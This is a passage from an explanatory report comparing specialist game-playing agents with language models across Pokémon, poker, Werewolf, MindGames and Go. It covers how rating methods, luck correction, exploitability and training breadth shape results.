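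The agents in *pkm-cabt-ppo* learned through self-play instead. Each has its own deck and practised only against that same deck, so it is specialised to one small part of one game and plays badly with any other deck. The most heavily trained agent won all 20 of its test games against a random player, but Kelidari and colleagues found in Gin Rummy that such wins are a very poor guide to how an agent would do against a strong opponent.

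An agent's ranking reflects both how well it plays and how well its deck suits it. Decks built around a Pokémon called Dragapult make up about half the field at human tournaments, but cosmiccreature saw no agent succeed with one during the first three weeks. A deck that works well for an expert may be too complicated for a simple program.

It isn't yet clear which methods did best overall. The contest also had a "Strategy Category", in which teams submitted a written report on their agent by 14 September. According to The Pokémon Company's *FAQ*, judges from the company, the AI firm HEROZ and the Matsuo Research Institute would choose eight finalists from these reports. The judges considered each agent's stability and the idea behind its deck as well as its results, so the finalists are not necessarily the eight strongest agents.

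Each of the eight teams receives $30,000, and the winner of the final gets another $50,000. The organisers scheduled the final for late 2026, and the official contest site doesn't list a winner. The final should show which of the eight agents is best at this card game, but it won't provide much evidence about how well language models play.

### Werewolf

In all of these games, an agent only has to name a move, whereas Werewolf is mostly conversation. In Game Arena's version, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a player to eliminate each night. During the day, everybody discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove a player. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect somebody. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves.

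The organisers had to change the usual rules to make the game interesting for language models. When they had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight roles, the villagers won 73% of the time. The Seer could announce its role, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. After the organisers stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made some other changes, the villagers' win rate fell to 57%.

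Eight language models then played about 31,500 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 mini came last. Google's models did best on a Google platform, under rules that Google had tested on one of them. This calls for some caution, but it probably didn't matter much, because the results depend on who won rather than on anyone's opinion of the play.

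Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly in the role of the Seer, who has to persuade the other players of something only the Seer knows. Skill at reading cards or calculating odds doesn't help much with this kind of persuasion.

No specialist took part in Werewolf either. A network like the one for Exploding Kittens couldn't have joined the discussion, because it can't read or write sentences. A specialist for Werewolf would need to contain a language model, or be one with extra training.

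### MindGames

Specialists of that sort did compete in MindGames, a contest at NeurIPS in 2025. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), an account by the organisers and participants, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four text-based games. One track combined the results of three games: Colonel Blotto, a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the word game Codenames. The other track used only Secret Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf. Each track had one division for open models of up to 9 billion parameters and another with no size limit.

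Colonel Blotto involves no conversation. Two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. With 20 troops each, a split of 8–8–4 beats 7–7–6 by winning the first two battlefields. But 10–5–5 beats 8–8–4, and 7–7–6 beats 10–5–5, so any fixed split can be beaten, as in rock–paper–scissors.

One team played Colonel Blotto with a 6.8-million-parameter network that wasn't a language model, and it won 78.4% of its games. The network was roughly a thousand times smaller than the models that most of the top teams in the small division used. It chose its moves without a language model, but part of its skill came from training examples that language models had provided.

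The team In2AI won both divisions of the three-game track with the same agent, which it made by training Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on the games through reinforcement learning. In the division without a size limit, the agent finished ahead of agents that used GPT-5, a leading model at the time, with prompts and no special training. Its rating was 38.0, against 37.1 for the next team. That gap could be luck, but it is still impressive that such a small model kept up.

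In2AI's agent is a language model trained as a specialist. It did well at three quite different games with a single set of weights, which no Pokémon or poker specialist described here has done. But it was trained for this contest, so its result doesn't show that it could play a fourth game any better than the model it started from.

The contest also shows how much a ranking can depend on opponents' mistakes. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find certain words on the board. The clue can't be one of the hidden words, and a player who breaks this rule loses immediately. In the final stage, 39% of Codenames games ended this way. In2AI broke the rule in 4 of its 69 games, and its opponents broke it in 34 of those games. A program that checked every clue before sending it would have won many games without being good at finding clues.

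Errors were an even bigger problem in Secret Mafia. The winner of the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129, and those errors ended 61 of the games. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, leaving hardly any time for bluffing. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects which agents survived other agents' errors.

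The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors because the software treated every invalid answer as a decision to cooperate. That kept the games going, but an agent could look cooperative when it had only failed to follow the format.

Special training helped small models in Secret Mafia too, at least in the tests that teams reported. One team gave its model a system for remembering events and working out roles, and the model's win rate dropped from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, it won 45% of its games with the same system. Another team gave up on training through self-play because its agent kept getting worse as the other players changed.

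The villagers, who start with no information, seem to gain the most from better methods. In one team's tests, improvements raised the villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while the mafia side was already winning about nine games in ten. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia, probably because their developers had trained them to be truthful. A specialist trained only to win would not have that reluctance, which could help it play this game better but also make it less suitable as an assistant.

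## Would another way of scoring give another winner?

The contests described so far measured success in Elo points, GXE, poker chips and games won. Switching measures often changes the order of agents that are close in strength, but is much less likely to change which kind of agent ranks higher. For example, each of the 20 trained Exploding Kittens agents that Ananda Kumar tested won at least 77% of its games against each of the two language models, so any of these measures would rank all 20 above both models.

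### From match results to ratings

Most ratings in this field rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent a rating R, and the chance that agent A beats agent B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters, and a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning. A computer fits the ratings by finding the numbers that make the observed results as likely as possible. With only two agents, this has a simple solution:

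gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses)

In the PokéAgent finals, FoulPlay's 50–14 win therefore implies a gap of about 221 points, and PA-Agent's 50–28 win a gap of about 101.

One match is a small sample, though. FoulPlay's true chance of beating its opponent in a single battle could plausibly be from 67% to 86%, or a lead of 120 to 320 points. For PA-Agent, the range is 53% to 74%, or 20 to 180 points. The ranges overlap, so the scores don't show that FoulPlay had the bigger advantage over its opponent.

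For a larger number of games n, the usual 95% margin of error on a win rate p is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 250 games and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 6.2 percentage points, or about 43 Elo points. Halving the margin takes four times as many games, and distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even one takes about 2,400. The 250 battles that PokéAgent required were spread over many opponents, so the margin for any one pairing is much wider.

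### Four ratings for the same battles

In its original form, Elo changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player with a 76% chance of winning gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss. Recent games affect the rating more than old ones. This makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but if a program hasn't changed, its old games are just as informative as its new ones. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the order of the games makes no difference.

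Glicko-1 is a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Karten and colleagues compared Elo, Glicko-1, GXE and Bradley–Terry on more than 1.6 million matches between agents. All four measures gave the same top three agents, each of which had played at least 250 games. From fourth place down, the rankings differed systematically, with the largest differences between Elo and Bradley–Terry. The researchers considered Glicko-1 the best compromise because it converged to nearly the same order as Bradley–Terry and can update a live ranking after every battle. For their main ranking, they still used a Bradley–Terry fit to each agent's full history.

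The choice of scoring method didn't affect first place in the ninth-generation qualifier, where FoulPlay finished ahead of the organisers' private agents on every measure. It could have affected which teams got the last few places in the finals. The organisers awarded two of the eight places by Elo, partly because a team could still raise its Elo late in the contest even after a bad start.

### Agents that beat each other in a circle

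A single rating ranks all agents in one order, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each of them wins 75% of its games against the next. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so A should be 191 points above B, and B 191 above C. A would then be 382 points above C, with a predicted win rate of 90%, but it actually wins 25%. The best fit gives all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every pairing is even.

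*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go, with two versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to describe the circular part of the results, the expanded ratings predicted the right favourite in all three.

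Ananda Kumar found many such circles in Exploding Kittens. In a tournament of 50 trained agents, 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20 formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if every match had been a coin toss. Some of these circles probably arose by chance, because each pair played only 500 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

The same 20 agents then played 2,000 games per pair, and the circles can be counted again from their win–loss records. In a trio without a circle, exactly one agent beats both of the others. An agent that beat s opponents beat both of the others in s × (s − 1) ÷ 2 trios. Across all 20 agents, this adds up to 1,035 of the 1,140 possible trios, so the other 105, or 9%, were circles.

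More games therefore removed some of the circles but left most. Results from the first tournament also suggest that the circles weren't all luck. In 26 of its 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. If the ratings had described the agents correctly, chance would have produced at most about five such results.

Circles in a small contest can easily be due to chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two circles in random samples of 1,000 games from their Werewolf results, but none in the full set of roughly 31,500 games.

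### First by games won, eighth by opponents beaten

Even without circles, the winner can depend on whether the organisers count games or matches. Ananda Kumar gives an example with two agents that each play four opponents. The table shows the share of games each agent wins.

| Opponent | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 52% |
| Second | 70% | 52% |
| Third | 45% | 52% |
| Fourth | 45% | 48% |
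| **All games** | **57.5%** | **51%** |
| **Matches won** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

X wins more games, but Y beats more opponents. Bradley–Terry ranks X first. When every pair plays the same number of games, its ranking depends only on each agent's total score, so a large win over a weak opponent can make up for several narrow losses.

In the 50-agent tournament, scoring by games won and scoring by opponents beaten gave different winners. The agent that won the largest share of its games, 58.5%, lost 11 of its 49 matches and came eighth by opponents beaten. The agent that beat the most opponents won 57.0% of its games and lost only two matches. The first agent won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, compared with 70% and 49% for the other. When the top 20 played again, the agent with the highest win rate in the full tournament came second by games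 won, despite losing more matches than it won.

Scoring by results against outside opponents gave yet another winner, because the agents that had trained most against fixed opponents did best on that measure. Across all 20 agents, rank by matches won barely predicted rank against the language models (correlation −0.12). Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents, and stating which of the three supports any headline claim.

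The best measure depends on the purpose. In a knockout contest, an agent has to beat each opponent it meets, so the match record is more relevant. Total games won is a better measure if the aim is to win as often as possible against a mixed field.

### Nash averaging

Totals also depend on who enters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three win half their games. If an exact copy of C then enters, B's average rises to 66% because it has two easy opponents, and A's falls to 34% because it has two hard ones. B then looks much better than A, although neither has changed. Near-copies are common in real contests, such as the PokéAgent battles, where most finalists built on the organisers' released agents.

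Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with this. They imagine a game in which two people each secretly pick an agent, and each person's payoff depends on the odds that their agent beats the other. This game has an equilibrium mix of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that weights the agents most evenly. Each agent's score is its average result against that mix, measured in log-odds, where zero means an even contest.

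For the original trio, the mix is one third of each agent. After the copy enters, A and B still make up a third each, and the two versions of C make up a sixth each. Every agent scores zero with or without the copy, so entering copies no longer helps anyone.

If one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it. In Game Arena's poker league, GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent, so Grok 4's 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini would not count under Nash averaging based on match wins. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 would be rated as equals, because each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2.

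The method can also weight games instead of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. It gave weight to a mix of games that were hard for the agents, and with those weights the human tied with the best programs. The researchers suggest that earlier reports of better-than-human play partly reflected a collection of games that suited the programs. The same problem could affect any comparison of specialists and language models that averages over a chosen set of games.

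One of the serious drawbacks of Nash averaging is that a tiny change in the results can cause a large change in the scores. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. If C wins 51% of its games against A, the three form a circle and tie. If A wins 51% instead, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight. B's score then depends only on its 20% win rate against A, so B drops from joint first to a clear last. Even 2,000 games between A and C wouldn't reliably show which case is true.

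Another drawback is that the user can't give important tasks more weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises this objection and adds that the scores may end up depending on just a few tasks. It proposes a voting system instead, in which each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights, and that their method is only as good as the selection of agents and tasks.

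### Luck in poker and roles in Werewolf

A better scoring formula can't correct for luck in the results. In poker, one player may get better cards. Duplicate poker reduces this problem by playing every deal twice with the cards swapped. Suppose A has two aces, B has two kings, and A wins 40 chips. In the replay, B has the aces but wins only 30. A finishes 10 chips ahead, and better cards don't explain the difference because each player held each hand once.

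Some luck remains, because the two hands can develop differently. In Game Arena, the models' decisions could also differ because they had seen different earlier hands. Hands from the same set of 100 aren't fully independent, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sets instead of single hands.

A method called AIVAT removes more of the luck. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a 100-chip pot before the last card, so their share is worth 80 chips on average. If the player wins, AIVAT subtracts 20 chips for good luck, and if the player loses, it adds 80 for bad luck, so the adjusted result is 80 either way. It makes similar corrections for the random choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proves that the corrections don't favour either player on average, and reports that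 they can cut the number of hands needed more than tenfold.

This can save a lot of money when testing language models. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 hands with AIVAT were about as precise as 150,000 without it. At the paper's quoted prices of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, the test would cost $350 to $1,500 instead of $10,500 to $45,000. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) points out that the saving is smaller when researchers know fewer of the players' strategies. Language models often can't report the probability of each of their moves, as specialist programs usually can, so the method works best when at least one player is a specialist.

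In Werewolf, the villagers win more often than the werewolves, so a model that happens to be a werewolf more often tends to have a lower win rate even if it plays well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculated each model's win rate separately for each role. They then set up an imaginary game with three players, two of whom each choose a model while the third chooses a role. The first two each try to get the higher win rate in that role, and the third tries to make the difference between their win rates as large as possible. The equilibrium gives more weight to roles that clearly separate good models from bad ones than to roles where the results are too noisy to tell them apart.

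Elo and two voting methods ranked all eight models in the same order as the role-based method, so the choice of scoring method didn't change the winner here. The role-based method separated the top models more clearly, whereas Elo put Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 only two points apart.

### What a perfect opponent could win

All of these scores still depend on the opponents. A weakness that no opponent notices won't affect the results. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which do well by exploiting those opponents' peculiar mistakes but are easy to exploit themselves.

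Exploitability, the measure of distance from equilibrium, doesn't depend on who entered. For a single agent, it is the average amount that a perfect opponent would win, if the opponent knew the agent's strategy but not its hidden cards or random choices. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two-player zero-sum games as

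(best result against the agent as first player + best result against it as second player) ÷ 2

Calculating this exactly requires finding the best reply in every situation the opponent could face. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games, including a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

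They used it to compare seven training methods over 7,000 runs. Three general-purpose reinforcement-learning methods did at least as well as four based on ideas from game theory. Scoring the resulting agents by direct matches instead gave largely similar results.

Different ways of scoring have given very different results in poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined programs from an annual computer poker competition. The best three in 2016 finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of one another. Yet for every program they tested, including two of those three, Lisý and Bowling found an opponent that could win several hundred big blinds per 100 hands against it. Folding every hand would have lost only 75. The programs played near-equilibrium strategies for a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical,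 and this left large weaknesses in the real game. Their rivals had made the same kind of simplification and didn't exploit those weaknesses.

Two-player no-limit hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, so Lisý and Bowling couldn't calculate exploitability exactly. Their method, local best response, tracks how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

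The true figure may be far higher. A perfect opponent would win about 50 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls. Against the same player, local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and nothing when it could only call or fold. A low result therefore doesn't prove that an agent is hard to exploit.

An agent can also be scored by training an opponent specifically to beat it, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, a specialist for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly in a three-player game, and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had therefore become harder to exploit, at least for opponents trained this way.

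These methods are much harder to use on language models. Local best response may have to query the agent on each of the 1,326 possible hands every time it evaluates a bet. With a single bet size, that could multiply the cost of a test by more than 1,300. At the prices in *PokerSkill*, a 1,000-hand test could cost about $93,000 to $400,000. Training an opponent also takes a great many games.

League results do give a rough lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect opponent would win at least as much as any real one. GPT-5 mini lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands in Game Arena, so its exploitability is at least that high. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent, so we can learn almost nothing from its results about how much a perfect opponent could win from it.

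## How far does a specialist's skill reach beyond its training?

A specialist can beat every other agent in its league and still have a weakness that none of them exploits. Many specialists practise largely against copies of themselves, which tend to share their weaknesses. Ananda Kumar tried an obvious remedy in Exploding Kittens, changing a single setting to add more practice against other kinds of opponent.

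### More practice against fixed opponents

In the last stage of training, each network played against a pool of opponents. In the baseline version, the pool had 30 fixed opponents, including a random player, a hand-written bot and the networks that had served as teachers. By the end, it also contained about 125 frozen copies of the learning network.

The new setting controlled how much practice was reserved for the fixed opponents. At 0.40, the program chose only among the fixed opponents 40% of the time and from the whole pool otherwise. At 0, it always chose from the whole pool. Ananda Kumar trained agents with each value and kept the teachers, the pool and the number of games the same.

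In the final tenth of training, the runs with the higher setting played 58% to 60% of their games against fixed opponents. Nobody logged this figure for the baseline, but four runs with similar pools and the setting at 0 ended at 28% to 31%.

| Training | Games won by the two language models | Wins against the random player | Wins against the hand-written bot | Average place among the top 20 agents |
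|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0) | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| More fixed opponents (0.40) | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Strongest group (0, different teachers and pool) | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The extra practice halved the language models' share of wins and improved the results against both simple programs. The drop in placing was smaller than 17.7 out of 20 suggests, because the baseline agents already averaged 14th. Most of the gap to the strongest group must have another cause, probably that group's different teachers or pool.

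Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained mostly against its own copies learns to beat strong players that play like it, while training against varied opponents prepares it for unfamiliar play. The study didn't test this, which would require varying the share of training games played against copies.

Another plausible explanation is that the agents became better at exploiting weak play. The teachers had trained only against a random player, so most of the fixed opponents were weak. All four outsiders in the tests were weak too. Two of them, the random player and the hand-written bot, were also in the practice pool, so only the language models were new. A strong opponent with an unfamiliar style would be a much better test.

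The experiment also used one random seed per recipe. The three agents in the table's second row are one network saved at three points during a single run, and the five baseline agents also come from a single run. The many test games give a reliable comparison of these particular networks, but a second pair of runs could give a different result.

### The attacks on Go programs

Much stronger specialists have had serious weaknesses too. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacking program could play unlimited games against KataGo and use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

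The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring's safety incorrectly and doesn't defend it until it is too late. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training of the attacker. People could learn it as well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

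KataGo's tens of millions of games against itself had not fixed the problem. If neither copy detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither will try to capture one, so the training games contain few examples to learn from.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second defence trained an attacker and a defender in turn for several rounds, and the third used a different type of network, a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it. The new attackers won 91% of games against KataGo's own defence, 81% against the repeated training and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the reliable new attacks still involved rings, so the programs had learned to handle particular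 examples without learning to handle rings in general.

These attacks show that a program with a very high rating can still have a large weakness, and that a determined opponent with enough practice can find it. They don't mean that KataGo is bad at facing new opponents in general, since it would still beat practically any human who didn't know the trick.

### An equilibrium in place of more opponents

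Some specialists approximate an equilibrium strategy to guard against opponents they have never met. The search project *PokaiTrainer* does this for VGC, Pokémon's official doubles format. At each decision, its agent builds a table of possible moves and replies, estimates the value of each combination and calculates a mix of moves that is hard to exploit.

The project compared this equilibrium version with one that used DUCT, FoulPlay's search rule. Both had the same network and the same lists of moves to consider. The DUCT version ran ten times as many iterations, which made its search take 21% longer. The two versions were about even over 2,048 games, with DUCT winning 51.7%. Each version then faced an opponent that had access to its move probabilities and hidden choices, but not to the move it was about to make. This opponent won 83.6% of its games against the DUCT version and 49.6% against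 the equilibrium version.

The equilibrium version was this safe only when it followed its calculated mix exactly. When it always played the most likely move in the mix, the informed opponent won 77.7% of the time. On the public ladder, the agent used a compromise that favoured its likelier moves, and the informed opponent won 52.3% of the time against that version. The search was identical in all three cases, so the difference came from how predictable the final choice was.

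The informed opponent chose its replies using the agent's own estimates of each position, so it couldn't discover that an estimate was wrong. KataGo's weakness was this kind of error. *PokaiTrainer* reports that its network is too optimistic early in battles, a fault that more training didn't remove. An opponent trained from scratch might learn to exploit it.

Gains against other versions of the same program can also be a poor guide to gains against people. A version of the agent with a much deeper search won 59.6% of its games against the regular version. On the ladder, it won 45 of 75 best-of-three sets, and the regular version won 44 of 75. Those samples are too small to rule out a modest improvement, but they don't clearly show the large advantage seen in the internal tests.

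### New teams

In VGC, each player brings six Pokémon, picks four for the battle and has two active at a time. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that there are about 10^139 possible teams. Most would be terrible. For the singles formats, Grigsby and colleagues estimate that serious players consider perhaps many thousands of meaningfully different teams viable, which is still far more than an agent can practise with equally.

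Angliss and colleagues trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams to see how the number of teams affects an agent. The best agent from each group then played 100 games against each of the others. In one test, both sides used the one team that all four agents had trained on. In another, they used four teams that none of the agents had seen.

| Agents, by number of training teams | Score with the familiar team | Score with the four new teams |
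|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 79–21 | 55–45 |
| 1 against 10 | 83–17 | 34–66 |
| 1 against 30 | 92–8 | 33–67 |
| 3 against 10 | 68–32 | 30–70 |
| 3 against 30 | 82–18 | 33–67 |
| 10 against 30 | 60–40 | 55–45 |

With the familiar team, agents trained on fewer teams always played better. With new teams, the agents trained on 10 or 30 teams beat the narrower ones about two to one. Training on 30 teams brought no visible improvement over training on 10. The 10-team agent beat the 30-team agent 55–45, but over 100 games that margin could easily be luck.

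The drop with the familiar team is to be expected, because an agent that practises with one team has to learn only one match-up, that team against itself, while 30 teams can produce 465. The broader agents had much less practice at each match-up, so more training might recover some of the lost strength.

This comparison is flawed because the best agents for different numbers of training teams came from different training methods. The final version, *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026), instead takes the method that did best with one team and applies it to increasing numbers of teams. It reports the same trade-off, with agents playing worse on familiar teams and better on new ones as the number of training teams grew. The agents also became easier to exploit.

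The one-team agent of 2025 shows how strong and how narrow a specialist can be. In matches where both sides used its team, it beat an intermediate player in all five games, won two of five against an advanced player, and won games against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. These results are almost no guide to how it would do with another team. With the new teams, it lost two games in three to agents that were much weaker than it was when playing with its original team.

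PokaiTrainer's agent trained on 663 publicly posted teams. Its developer, Max Yu, didn't repeat the training with fewer teams, so we can't tell how much the variety helped. Later matches provide some evidence of how the agent plays with unfamiliar teams. Yu let Showdown users challenge the agent and choose its team, and in 52 of these matches it used one of 12 teams that users supplied. It won 39 and lost 13, which was at least as good as its 18–13 record with teams that Yu provided.

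Seven of the 12 teams didn't match any training team on all six species, but they may still have been close to one, since a single different Pokémon is enough to prevent a match. The challengers' ratings are unknown, and two users played 45 of the 83 matches between them. The result is encouraging but doesn't measure how much strength the agent loses with a new team.

Search may partly explain why the agent coped with unfamiliar combinations of Pokémon. A program with the exact rules can calculate what each move would do, while a network that doesn't search must rely on what it learned from other combinations. *PokaiTrainer* found that even a shallow search with a simple scoring rule beat all of its trained networks when they played without search.

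Yu also trained a network to play without search, using a recipe similar to VGC-Bench's that included 256,000 games of self-play. It lost 70% of its games to a network that was trained only to imitate people but used search during play. These tests used 16 teams from the same public collection as the training teams, so they show that search helps in general, but not whether it helps with new teams.

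### New rule sets

Changing the rules alters the game more than changing the team does. In the first two generations of Pokémon, attacks are relatively weak and battles are long. By the fourth, many Pokémon can knock out an opponent with a single move, so each decision carries more risk and players plan fewer turns ahead. Grigsby and colleagues write that some fundamentals carry over between generations, but competitive play depends on each one's details.

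Kakuna, a Metamon network, plays five generations with a single set of weights. The table gives Karten and colleagues' estimates of its GXE against people in each generation's main competitive format, alongside those for the older SyntheticRL-V2, which was trained on only the first four generations.

| Network | Parameters | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 200 million | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
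| Kakuna | 142 million | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |

Kakuna is better than an average opponent under all five rule sets. It is smaller than SyntheticRL-V2 and plays one more generation, yet its scores in the first four are either higher than SyntheticRL-V2's or within two points of them. A single network can evidently learn several versions of Pokémon without getting much worse at any of them. However, Kakuna learned from far more battles than SyntheticRL-V2, so we can't tell from these scores whether learning one generation helped with another.

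Kakuna trained on all five generations, so its scores are not evidence that it could play a sixth. To test that, researchers would have to leave one generation out of the training data and have the network play it. They could compare its results with those of a network trained on every generation and one never trained on Pokémon.

The five scores also don't show which rules Kakuna has learned best. In the third generation, even top players are not far ahead of the median player by GXE, so its 63% there may reflect more skill than it seems to. In the first generation, its 82% is well within the range of the best human players.

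Metamon's method carried over to the ninth generation's more complicated rule set, but this took new data, more self-play and several rounds of training. Karten and colleagues note that it was unclear at first whether the method would cope. The best network they had released by July 2025 had a GXE of 50%, level with an average opponent. Kakuna reached 71% five months later.

### New games

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example of a training method that works for several games. In 2017, its algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It had the rules of each game but no examples of human play, and it beat a leading program in each game.

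DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, each starting from random weights. Their outputs also differ in size, with the chess network scoring 4,672 possible moves, the shogi network 11,259 and the Go network 362. Nothing the chess network had learned carried over to the shogi network, although the two games have much in common.

Student of Games, a later DeepMind method, extended this approach to hidden information. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player they usually can't see. Even a general method may need substantial changes for a new game. PokaiTrainer builds on Student of Games, but Yu had to change the search considerably. In the four earlier games only one player moves at a time, whereas Pokémon players choose at the same time, and a single pair of choices can have hundreds of outcomes.

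Other researchers have tried to reuse the trained network itself on new boards and games. In 2021, Dennis Soemers and colleagues used AlphaZero-style networks that can handle boards of different sizes, with a shared format for describing pieces and moves. Networks trained on a small board could often play a larger version of the same game well without more training. Transfer between different games was much less reliable.

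In 2022, Google researchers trained one network, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, on recordings of 41 Atari games, and it played them at roughly human level overall. They left five other games out of this training. Before testing the network on each of these, they trained it further on a small amount of play from that game. It then did better than a network that had started from scratch, but this wasn't a zero-shot test because of the further training.

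Gato's developers ran similar tests on four held-out tasks. Earlier training on hundreds of games helped on some of them but not on the Atari game Boxing, possibly because Boxing looks so different from the other games.

NitroGen, a more recent network from NVIDIA and several universities, learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, its success rates were up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of networks trained from scratch. A gain of that size would, for example, raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. This is the broadest of these tests, but NitroGen learned by imitating human players, not by reinforcement learning. The games also mostly involved moving and reacting, so the results don't show whether skill at poker would help with a new card game.

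### What a new game costs

A specialist that can't transfer its skill has to be trained again for each new game. The table shows three training efforts, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the games, chips and levels of play differ.

| Specialist | Games or records used | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million self-play games | 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games for 9 hours |
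| Metamon, five generations | More than 20 million battle records | A machine with eight graphics processors |
| PokaiTrainer | About 83,000 self-play games and 122,804 human games | About 265 hours of graphics-processor time |

PokaiTrainer needed far fewer games because it searches at every decision and learns from many of the positions it considers during the search. Each game therefore takes more computation. Generating the games took 250 hours of processor time, which Yu split across ten graphics processors to finish in about 25 hours. Training the network on the results took roughly another 15 hours.

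Going by its chess figures, AlphaZero used 45,000 chip-hours for self-play alone, about 170 times PokaiTrainer's total. AlphaZero became superhuman, while PokaiTrainer's agent settled at a GXE of 72% to 74% against people. Extra training at the same scale didn't help much. After eight more rounds, the new network won only 50.8% of its games against the old one. A much larger budget might do better, but nobody has tested that.

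A simpler game can require only a modest amount of training. The best agent in Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens tests took about 1.1 million matches to train, with 250,000 for its teacher and 870,000 for the agent itself. Without better transfer between games, a developer who wanted agents for 100 such games would need around 110 million matches.

Human work is harder to count than computing, and it may matter more for an unusual game. Somebody has to build a simulator that is fast and follows the rules exactly. Yu wrote a new engine that resolves a typical turn about 26 times as fast as Showdown. In a check of 500 randomly chosen turns, six came out differently from Showdown, which led Yu to four bugs. To catch others, Yu now runs more than 600 small test scenarios and has replayed 527 recorded human battles. The agent still can't handle an ability called Illusion and forfeits any game where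 it comes up.

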